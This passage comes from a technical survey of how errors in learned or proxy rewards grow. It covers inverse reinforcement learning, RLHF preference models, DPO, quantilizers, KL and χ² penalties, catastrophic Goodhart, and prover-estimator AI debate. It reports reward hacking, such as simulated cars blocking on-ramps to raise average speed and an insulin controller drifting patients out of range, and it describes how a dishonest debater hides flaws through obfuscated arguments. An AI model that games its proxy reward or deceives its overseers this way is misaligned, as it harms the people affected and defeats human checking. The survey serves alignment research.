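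A more practical requirement is that a model tolerates any small change in the observed policy. Skalse and Abate prove that a model keeps the reward error within ε for all policy errors up to δ exactly when any two reward functions more than ε apart lead to policies more than δ apart. If two very different goals led to almost the same behaviour, a small error could make the learner confuse them.

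If all reward functions are possible, no continuous behavioural model passes this test for any ε below 1 and any positive δ. In the tea example, θ = 0.001 and θ = −0.001 are opposite preferences, but they give probabilities of 0.50025 and 0.49975, so the choices of someone who is almost indifferent reveal little about which option they prefer.

Skalse and Abate show that excluding small reward functions does not remove the problem. Even if every reward function has the same overall size, that size can come almost entirely from shaping terms, which have no effect on behaviour. A minimum size for the part that does affect behaviour would help. If the learner knew that |θ| was at least 1, the probability of tea would be either at least 0.73 or at most 0.27. An error in p would then have to reach 0.46 before the learner could infer the opposite preference.

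### The discount rate and the effects of actions

One of Skalse and Abate's most surprising results is that if the learner gets a single parameter, the discount rate, even slightly wrong, none of the three behavioural models is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, unless actions have no influence on what happens next.

For example, a person can go straight from the start to the end for a reward of 1, or detour through an intermediate state for no reward. Adding a shaping term of size 1,000 gives a reward of 990 for stepping onto the detour and a penalty of 1,000 for the next step.

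| Reward function | Value of detour at discount 0.99 | Value of detour at discount 0.98 | Value of direct route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| With shaping term | 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0 | 990 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 10 | 1 |

A person with a discount rate of 0.99 behaves the same way under both reward functions, preferring the direct route. Suppose this person's true reward includes the shaping term. A learner that assumes a discount rate of 0.98 can explain the behaviour perfectly with the original reward function. But if an agent plans with a rate of 0.98, the detour scores 9 higher under the true reward, while the direct route scores 1 higher under the inferred reward. Evaluating the result at the person's own discount rate doesn't solve the problem, because a shaping term that cancels at 0.98 can cause the same reversal at 0.99.

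Reducing the error in the discount rate doesn't limit the distortion either if rewards can be arbitrarily large. With discount rates of 0.99 and 0.9899, a shaping term of size 100,000 again leaves a difference of 10. If no shaping term could exceed 1,000, the same mismatch would leave at most 0.1. Limiting the size of rewards therefore limits how much the error can be amplified.

The learner also needs a transition model, which gives the probability of each outcome of an action. Any error in this model has a similar effect, through redistribution, which changes the rewards for individual outcomes but keeps their average the same. Skalse and Abate give the example of a grid that may or may not be slippery. On the slippery grid, a move to the right goes straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 for each of these outcomes, and another could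 give −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both give an average reward of 1 for trying to go right on the slippery grid, but without slipping, the first gives 1 and the second gives −1. If the person's grid is slippery and the learner assumes that it isn't, the learner can infer the opposite of the true goal.

By contrast, a wrong temperature parameter β adds no error as measured by STARC distance, because changing β only rescales the inferred reward and STARC distance ignores scale. Scale does matter if someone later adds the inferred reward to another quantity, such as a monetary cost.

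### Why the two analyses disagree

In the tea example, the learner assumed β = 1 instead of 2 and so inferred θ = 1 instead of 0.5. Hong and colleagues would count this as an error of 0.5, while Skalse and Abate would count it as no error. Skalse and Abate are stricter about discount rates, where they tolerate no error and Hong and colleagues give a finite bound.

This second difference arises mostly because the analyses allow different reward functions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify one true parameter and that the likelihood curves downwards in every direction. If the learner's set of possible rewards lets a shaping term vary without changing the behaviour that the assumed model predicts, the likelihood is flat in that direction, so c is zero and the amplification factor 2/c is infinite. In the grid-world experiments, only the goal's reward could vary, so the learner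 could not infer a shaping term.

Another difference is that Hong and colleagues average over datasets and the states the person visits, at the true reward, whereas Skalse and Abate require robustness for every possible reward function, so a single bad pair of reward functions violates the requirement. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this is a worst-case definition and describe a probabilistic version. If the true reward belongs to some set with 95% probability, the learner searches only that set, and the model is ε-robust on it, then the inferred reward is within ε of the truth with at least 95% probability.

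The two sets of theorems are therefore compatible, and a useful tolerance depends on ruling out some reward functions in advance. This restriction is an assumption about what people want, and Skalse and Abate warn that the true reward must satisfy it. Observing the person more often in the same environment can't confirm this assumption, because shaping terms don't affect behaviour there. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Cao and colleagues showing that combining observations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

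The same article reviews other evidence on wrong behavioural models. Chan and colleagues found in experiments that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the models improve. Freedman and colleagues found that a mistake about which options a person had available can be catastrophic. Learning the behavioural model from data is also difficult. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner that prefers simple explanations and infers the model and the reward together always faces degenerate solutions, which fit the data but misrepresent what the person wants.

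### Near-certain preferences

Developers of language models usually infer goals from comparisons instead of demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two responses, and developers fit a reward model to the choices. The usual behavioural model is the Bradley–Terry model, which is Boltzmann rationality for a choice between two options. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores.

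In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) studied how errors in some preference probabilities affect predictions of others. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of preferring A to C are the odds of preferring A to B multiplied by the odds of preferring B to C. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.99 and B to C with probability 0.02. The odds of preferring A to C are then 99 × 0.0204 = 2.02, or a probability of 0.67.

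If training changes the first probability by about 1%, the prediction can range from 50% (at 0.9801) to 99.5% (at 0.9999). (Xu and Kankanhalli print 96% instead of 99.5%, but their formula gives 99.5%.) At the original values, a small change in the first probability changes the prediction by about 22 times as much. Two reward models could therefore agree almost perfectly on their training comparisons and differ widely on a comparison outside that data.

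Large amplification factors occur only when both known preferences are strong and point in opposite directions. If the two preference probabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, Xu and Kankanhalli's formula gives a factor above 2 in about 7% of cases and above 10 in about 0.3%. The problem is therefore most serious for datasets with many near-unanimous judgements. The developer can weaken these strong preferences, which makes the model less sensitive but also less faithful to the data. Asking people to rank three or more responses at once also shrinks the region of probabilities where the model is sensitive, but each judgement costs more.

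To test whether the effect also occurs in a language model, Xu and Kankanhalli trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on artificial preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal was preferred to the second in 99% of comparisons. They varied how often the second was preferred to the third in steps of 5 percentage points and never compared the first with the third. After training, they asked each model for its preferences 200 times. Small changes in the data sometimes shifted the learned preferences from near 0 to near 1. However, some of these jumps happened where the theory predicts little sensitivity, and Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that the model's existing biases and difficulties in training contributed. The experiment therefore confirms that learned preferences can be fragile, without establishing that the formula explains why.

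### Recent work on language models

A system that makes correct assumptions about people can still produce a bad result if it cannot represent their preferences. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines direct preference optimization (DPO), the method Xu and Kankanhalli used in their experiment. DPO trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Its derivation assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can represent only some reward functions. DPO finds the closest one the network can represent, and which one is closest depends on which comparisons appear most often in the dataset.

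Their example has three responses, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and chooses the responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. Suppose almost all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. People prefer the first, so DPO raises θ, and the second response becomes the least likely even though it is the best. Raising θ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the average reward from 2 to 1.97. If the dataset had mostly compared the first two responses, DPO would have lowered θ and the average reward would have risen.

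In this example, people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and even unlimited data would not prevent the failure. According to Gopalan and colleagues, standard two-stage RLHF, which trains a reward model first, cannot reduce the average reward in this way. They propose AuxDPO, which adds variables to the training objective to approach the two-stage result. In their tests on language models, it consistently outperformed DPO at matching human preferences not in the training data.

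*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different method, which uses both a preference model and a reference policy, an estimate of the policy that produced the responses. The method converges to the right answer if either is correct, so the preference model can be completely wrong as long as the reference policy is right. The guarantee does not cover the case in which both are slightly wrong.

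*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) derives a lower bound on the loss from a given number of queries when feedback is biased on a fraction of inputs. The bound arises because two different sets of human preferences can produce nearly indistinguishable feedback on those inputs. It depends on how common the biased inputs are, how large the bias is and how much the two sets of preferences differ. The bound no longer applies if the learner can direct its queries to the biased inputs, which requires knowing where people's feedback is unreliable.

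*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) comes closest to the tolerance statements of control engineering. Its perturbation class is feedback from several sources whose total deviation from the true preferences stays within a fixed budget, and it bounds the learner's regret in terms of that budget. A lower bound grows with the budget in the same way, so no algorithm can improve much on this dependence. The guarantees concern comparison probabilities instead of the reward function itself, since comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

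## How far can an imperfect reward be optimised before the true goal suffers?

Developers train an agent to maximise a proxy reward, which only approximates what people want, and any error in that reward can affect what the agent does. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate the flow of human drivers. The true goal is a short total commute, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. In ordinary traffic, higher average speeds accompany shorter commutes. But when the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so that highway traffic ran freely while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely.

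The proxy was accurate for ordinary driving and failed on behaviour that human drivers almost never show. A tolerance for a proxy reward therefore has to limit both how wrong the proxy is and how far the agent optimises it.

### Errors with a known maximum

The simplest guarantees assume that the error is below some limit in every situation. They usually concern a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent takes an action in each state, receives a reward and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount rate is γ, the total value of a policy is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

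The simulation lemma compares the value of one policy in two MDPs, such as the real world and a model of it. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to Kearns and Singh's work on exploration. Let ε be the largest error in any reward, and let p be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. The largest error in value, E, then satisfies

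E ≤ ε + γ·p/(1 − γ) + γ·E.

The first term is the reward error in the current step. The second is the cost of landing in the wrong state, which happens with probability at most p and can cost at most the whole future value, 1/(1 − γ). The third is the same error again from the next step onwards. Solving for E gives

E ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + γ·p/(1 − γ)².

The transition error is divided by 1 − γ twice, because the model can be wrong at every step and each mistake can affect all later rewards. (Most papers measure transition error by the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is 2p, so their formula has an extra 2 in the denominator.) *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives a version for rewards on any scale, in which the transition term is also proportional to the largest reward.

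| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible value | 10 | 100 |
| Amplification of a reward error | 10 | 100 |
| Amplification of a transition error, in the usual units (2p) | 45 | 4,950 |
| Value error for p = 1%, simulation lemma | 0.9 | 99 |
| Value error for p = 1%, exact worst case | 0.83 | 49.7 |
| Largest p that guarantees regret below 10% of the largest value | 0.58% | 0.053% |

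The exact worst cases come from Lobel and Parr's improved bound. They noticed that the original proof lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, without checking how much is left to misplace. After t steps, the real and modelled distributions still share at least (1 − p)ᵗ of their probability. Using this gives

E ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

To show that no smaller bound is possible, Lobel and Parr use a world with two states. In the true world, an agent in the first state stays there forever and earns a reward of 1 per step. In the model, it earns 1 − ε per step and has probability p of moving at each step to the second state, where it earns nothing. For γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, the chance of moving has the same effect as lowering the discount factor γ to 0.9801.

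In the last row of the table, the agent plans with the wrong model. The model may undervalue the best policy by E and overvalue the chosen one by E, so the regret can be up to 2E. A model that misplaces 0.1% of the probability at each step is therefore not accurate enough to guarantee a regret below 10% when γ = 0.99.

### Planning for a whole set of models

A robust MDP represents model uncertainty as a set of possible models, which the designer specifies. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over that set. If the errors in different states are independent, an algorithm can solve the problem by working backwards, using at each step the lowest expected future value that any model in the set gives. Like the small-gain theorem, this method may guard against combinations of errors that never occur together.

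Consider two machines that never break down in the nominal model, one earning a reward of 1 per step and the other 0.6. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, their values are 100 and 60, so an ordinary planner chooses the first. If the first machine's probability of breaking down permanently could be as high as 1% per step, its worst-case value is 50.3, and a robust planner chooses the second. The robust planner makes this choice whenever the permitted probability exceeds 0.67%. If the nominal model is correct, choosing the second machine reduces the value obtained by 40.

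The same approach does nothing for some reward errors. If the proxy can be wrong by up to c in every state, the worst case lowers the value of every policy by exactly c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same and the robust planner chooses the same policy as an ordinary one. Robustness changes the decision only when the permitted error differs between states. Laidlaw and colleagues also object that in many realistic cases the proxy can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in some states, so no useful c exists.

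### When the error is small only on average

Developers normally measure a reward model's average error on a dataset, but a small average error doesn't limit the regret. Suppose that a disastrous action accounts for one in 10,000 choices in the dataset. The learned reward for this action is 1, although its true reward is 0. The learned reward is correct for every other action, and the best of these has a reward of 0.9. The average error is only 0.0001, but an agent that maximises the learned reward always takes the disastrous action, so its regret is 0.9, the largest possible.

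This example removes the limit on the error in every state, which the simulation lemma depends on. A weaker guarantee still holds if every action appears often enough in the data. If each action makes up at least a fraction d of the choices, an average error of e limits the regret of a single choice to e/d. If d is one in 10,000, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00001.

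For language models, this tolerance is too small to be useful. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ token sequences that the paper's reward model could score, so at least one must have a probability below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the simulation lemma for transition errors that are small only on average over the data. Its bound has a second term that grows with the difference between the evaluated policy and the policy that collected the data. Designers who know only the average error therefore have to limit how far the agent departs from the data-collecting policy, which the guarantees below do in different ways.

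### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that optimises only to a chosen degree. Her motivating example was an agent told to make money on the stock market, which might cause a crash because nobody had told it that crashes are bad. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the trades that people make. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that ranks these actions by expected proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. When q is 1, it imitates the human traders, and as q approaches 0, it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

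Picking from the top fraction q makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If a cost that the proxy omits is never negative, its average can therefore rise to at most 1/q times its average under the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the examples of a 0.1-quantilizer, whose expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer, whose expected cost is at most 100 times as high.

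To see how this acts as a margin, suppose the true reward is the proxy reward minus a hidden cost. The base actions have proxy rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their hidden cost averages 0.005.

| q | Average proxy reward | Hidden cost, at most | True reward, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.0 |

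The best guarantee comes from q = 0.1. At q = 0.01 the guarantee is no better than plain imitation would give, and at smaller values of q it soon becomes worthless. Designers who know only the average cost cannot prove a better guarantee, because the whole cost might come from the actions that the proxy ranks highest.

The designers need to know that average, and the base distribution has to be safe. *when to use quantilization* defends a related assumption by arguing that a teacher may forget to mention some failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. MIRI acknowledges that repetition is a further problem. A quantilizer that chooses separately at each of ten steps, with q = 0.1, can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution. That is the relevant factor if the harm depends on the whole sequence, as when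 many small trades together cause a crash.

### Stopping at the right angle

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to decide when to stop training. It describes a policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A policy's value is the sum of each frequency times its corresponding reward. Each policy is therefore a point in a many-dimensional space, and each reward function is a direction in which value increases. The angle θ between the proxy and the true reward, which is equivalent to one of the STARC distances, measures how wrong the proxy is.

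The possible policies fill a region with flat walls. Training first moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward as long as θ, the angle between the proxy and the true reward, is below 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a wall, it has to slide along the wall in a new direction. Suppose this direction is 70 degrees from the proxy and θ is 30 degrees. If the proxy lies between the new direction and the true reward, the true reward is 100 degrees from the new direction. Each unit of movement then raises the proxy by 0.34 and lowers the true reward by 0.17.

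A step is safe for every true reward within θ of the proxy if the angle between the step and the proxy is at most 90° − θ. This gives the stopping rule. Training should stop when

(gain in proxy value) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (size of the proxy reward).

For θ = 30°, that means stopping when the proxy rises at less than half its steepest possible rate. The threshold is 17% of that rate for θ = 10° and 87% for θ = 60°. The published pseudocode reverses this inequality, but the theorem and its corollary are correct. If the proxy rises more and more slowly during training, no other stopping point on the same path has a better worst case.

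The rule is pessimistic. In the example with the wall, the true reward could also lie on the near side of the proxy, 40 degrees from the direction of travel. It would then rise by 0.77 for each unit of movement, and stopping would forgo that gain.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random MDPs with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended them to produce proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of about 30,000 experiments, optimising the proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The stopping rule prevented every such drop, but it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

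In these experiments, the researchers could calculate θ because they had constructed the true reward, but developers rarely have this advantage. If developers assume too small a θ, the rule may in the worst case do no better than unlimited optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expensive expert judgements.

They also found the policy with the best worst case of any policy, on or off the training path. It maximises the part of the occupancy measure that points in the proxy's direction, minus tan θ times the part at right angles to it. This is a robust MDP in which the reward's direction is uncertain. Since tan θ grows without limit as θ approaches 90 degrees, the penalty on the part at right angles becomes very large when the proxy is poor.

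### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues replace the angle with a correlation, which is easier to estimate. They call a proxy r-correlated if it has correlation r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Such a proxy may be completely wrong about behaviour that the base policy never shows.

The distance from the base policy is a χ² (chi-squared) divergence between occupancy measures. For each action in each state, take the difference between the new frequency and the base frequency, square it and divide by the base frequency, then add up the results. (In this version the frequencies add up to 1.) Their theorem is

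true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)],

where each gain is measured against the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The policy must also avoid everything that the base policy never does.

The proof bounds the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain. Under the base policy, this part has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy at divergence χ² can raise that mean by at most the standard deviation, √(1 − r²), times √χ². Any proxy gain beyond this must come from the true reward.

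With r = 0.9, √(1 − r²) is 0.44. A policy with a χ² of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.8 then has a guaranteed true gain of at least 0.40. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² of 4, the bound falls to −0.08, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. With r = 0.5, the bound is positive only if the proxy gain is at least 87% of the largest gain possible at that divergence.

This percentage also appeared in the stopping rule for an angle of 60 degrees. A correlation r is the cosine of an angle θ, so √(1 − r²) is sin θ. Since √χ² is a distance between occupancy measures, the two guarantees use the same condition with different measures of distance. The χ² distance divides by the base frequency, so a shift towards rare behaviour counts as a much longer move, which is appropriate if the proxy is least reliable there.

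A designer who has an estimate of r can calculate the bound without knowing the true reward. But for every r below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which the bound is zero or negative for every permitted policy, even though some policy improves on the base policy by both measures. In such cases an agent that maximises the bound stays at the base policy or does something equally safe.

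They trained agents in five environments, with several kinds of penalty for departing from the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
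| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the base policy. Agents trained with the χ² penalty on occupancy beat the base policy in all five environments. However, each penalised result is for the best of several penalty strengths, and finding the best one required the true reward. The theorem gives a recommended strength, but these results do not show how well an agent does with it.

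The glucose results show why the penalty should apply to occupancy. A controller for diabetes patients learned to give slightly less insulin because the proxy emphasised the cost of insulin. Its actions stayed close to the base policy's at each step, but the small differences accumulated and pushed patients far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on actions alone cannot in general guarantee an improvement, even if it uses χ² instead of KL. Penalising actions and penalising occupancy are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they differ when developers optimise a model over long conversations or tool use.

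For the language model, a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The χ² penalty did better than the usual KL penalty by 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation across runs with the KL penalty (0.27). More clearly, both penalties prevented the collapse to 9.16. The "true" reward was itself an imperfect stand-in, since Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

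### Rare but enormous errors

In RLHF, developers usually maximise the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. Whether this penalty can make up for errors in the reward depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

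Suppose the proxy's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A new policy raises this probability to 10/t and otherwise behaves like the base model.

| t | Base probability | New probability | Rise in average proxy reward | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 15 | 0.020 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

As t grows, the proxy gain stays the same and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The true reward hardly changes, because the new policy behaves differently only once in 1,000 or 100,000 responses. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. If the proxy reward had instead been normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.020 could have raised its average by at most 0.2.

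KL fails here because it depends on the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become. In the first row, the extreme responses became a billion times as likely, but the logarithm of a billion is only 21 and the policy gives such a response once in 1,000 times, so the KL stays small. A 0.01-quantilizer could have made them at most 100 times as likely. The χ² bound also rules out this policy. If the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent of the error, its correlation with the proxy is a respectable 0.76, but the bound subtracts 655 from a proxy gain of only 11 standard deviations. Heavy tails are therefore consistent with both guarantees, and the KL penalty fails because KL is a weaker measure of distance.

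With thinner tails, a KL penalty can work. The optimal policy multiplies the base probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), where U is the proxy reward. If U is the true reward V plus an error X, this factor is e^(V/β) times e^(X/β). When V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on V, so V rises just as it would without any error. Kwa and colleagues conclude that weakening the penalty can then raise the true reward without limit, if the true reward has no upper limit. (They state this for all light-tailed errors, but the average of e^(U/β) must be finite for every β, which is true of normal distributions and false of exponential ones.)

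The error must be independent of the true reward, V. In one counterexample, V is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For ordinary responses, with V between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. For all others, it is zero. The error therefore averages zero at every value of V, and its tails are thin. Yet if an agent accepts only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a very high threshold, nearly all of them are ordinary responses with large errors. As the threshold rises, their average true reward approaches zero, the same as with no optimisation.

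To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normally distributed. On random tokens, the smaller model's rewards also looked normal, while the larger model's were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for token sequences with very high rewards. A policy that produced the best sequence they found in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model, but would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, a policy could sample only from the best 1 in 600,000 of the chat model's own responses. These models therefore showed no sign of catastrophic Goodhart, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

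The thin tails do not explain an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that optimising small reward models too far lowers the true reward. This should not happen if errors are thin-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true reward, so that responses with a large positive error tend to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

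Developers could rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but this could introduce a new error. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example, so a trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

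## What tolerances do proofs about debate and shutdown state?

Limiting how far an AI system optimises its reward is safer if people can also check the system's work and switch it off. There are now proofs about checking and proofs about shutdown that state how much error they tolerate.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about a question too hard for a human judge to answer alone. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One system writes the code, and the other claims that a particular function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes one step. Eventually they disagree only about something simple, such as which version of a library the program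 uses. The judge can check that without understanding the rest of the code.

This works only if the critic can find the flaw. In 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can hide it by splitting an easy question into hard ones. Suppose x is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but no known efficient method finds its factors. The dishonest debater says that x is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot tell which, so it has no reliable way to win. Such obfuscated arguments also arose unplanned in Barnes's experiments.

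A 2024 protocol avoids the problem by making the debater write out the entire argument in a form that people could check. This gives up debate's main advantage, which is that the judge and debaters examine only a small part of the argument.

### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the step-by-step structure but change the opponent's task. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The opponent, called the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find a flaw.

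1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. It also splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution for the subclaims, which covers every combination of true and false. A random draw from it shows whether the claim would follow, and the protocol compares the result with the estimator's earlier probability. The prover gains if the two differ in the direction it named and loses if they differ in the other direction.
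4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
5. In the last round, the human judge decides the remaining claim, and the protocol compares the estimator's probability with the verdict.

After step 1, the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover has to pick one, and that subclaim is probably true, so the estimator's probability is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error falls to 1 point. The prover therefore gains little, while the estimator can still give the original claim a low probability.

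The proof shows that for every prover there is an estimator that keeps these gains small. It constructs the estimator by starting with equal probabilities and adjusting them whenever a simple calculation, using the prover's own strategy, can tell them from the truth on average. Only a limited number of adjustments are needed. However, each adjustment requires the correct answers, so no one can carry out this procedure, and developers would have to find a good estimator by training.

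### Stability as an amplification factor

The danger for an honest prover is that the estimator might spread small errors over many subclaims, so that each probability looks nearly right but together they make a true claim look false. To rule this out, the theorem assumes ρ-stability, where ρ is an amplification factor. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, then the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated.

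Suppose four of six studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that more than half do. If any one of the four is wrong, the claim fails. Suppose also that there is a 4% chance that exactly one of the four, chosen at random, is wrong. Each of the four is then wrong with probability 1%, and the conclusion is wrong with probability 4%. No other pattern of errors with the same 1% limit per study makes the conclusion wrong more often, so ρ is 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get the same figure for a large literature in which two thirds of the studies support the drug. In the worst pattern there, a random quarter of the supporting studies are wrong together.

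| What the conclusion requires | ρ | Error in the conclusion if each subclaim is wrong with probability 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 100 true subclaims | 1 | up to 1% |
| A majority, when two thirds are true | 4 | up to 4% |
| All of 100 true subclaims | 100 | up to 100% |

The smallest ε that can make the conclusion certain to fail is 1/ρ, or 25% for the majority. The same reciprocal relation holds between a matrix's condition number and its distance from the nearest singular matrix.

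The last row of the table describes a mathematical proof with 100 essential steps. An estimator that assumes exactly one step is wrong can give each step a 99% chance of being correct and the conclusion a 0% chance. Those estimates are reasonable for an obfuscated argument with one hidden flaw. The protocol cannot distinguish such an argument from a correct proof, so it rejects both.

The protocol therefore needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Without stability, an honest prover may lose, but a dishonest one still cannot win on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether another protocol could work without assuming stability. They suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

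### How the tolerance shrinks with depth

Errors can grow by a factor of ρ in every round, so the protocol also makes the rewards ρ times larger in each round. Suppose the estimator's error on the current claim is e, its largest error on any subclaim is e′, and the reward has scale s. Against an honest prover, the estimator can gain at most

s·(ρe′ − e).

The prover then chooses the subclaim with error e′. In the next round the scale is ρs, so by the same formula the estimator loses ρs·e′, exactly what it gained before. This repeats until the judge's verdict, when the estimator has nothing left to gain. Over the whole debate, the estimator therefore loses more by lying than it can gain, and an honest prover's expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of times the claim is split.

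If ρ is 4 and d is 5, this reward is 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096. The reward in the last round can be as large as 1. A prover that is right on only 95% of questions may earn only about 95% of 1/4,096, so training has to detect a difference of about 0.000012.

A second theorem gives a lower bound on the accuracy of trained systems. It assumes that training reaches an equilibrium in which the estimator responds as well as it can to the prover's strategy. Its other two premises are that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that its way of splitting claims is ρ-stable. If each of these two fails on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of inputs, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of inputs correctly. For 95% accuracy, ε is 0.01, which gives the following tolerances.

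| ρ | Depth d | Honest prover's reward, at least | Inputs on which each premise may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1/64 | 156 per million |
| 4 | 5 | 1/4,096 | 2.4 per million |
| 2 | 10 | 1/2,048 | 4.9 per million |
| 4 | 10 | 1/4,194,304 | 2.4 per billion |

The tolerance is this small because an honest prover might lose about 1 on an input where a premise fails. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, one such loss would cancel the guaranteed reward from about 4,000 other inputs.

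The estimator also needs a lot of computation. The theorem's upper limit on its size is proportional to

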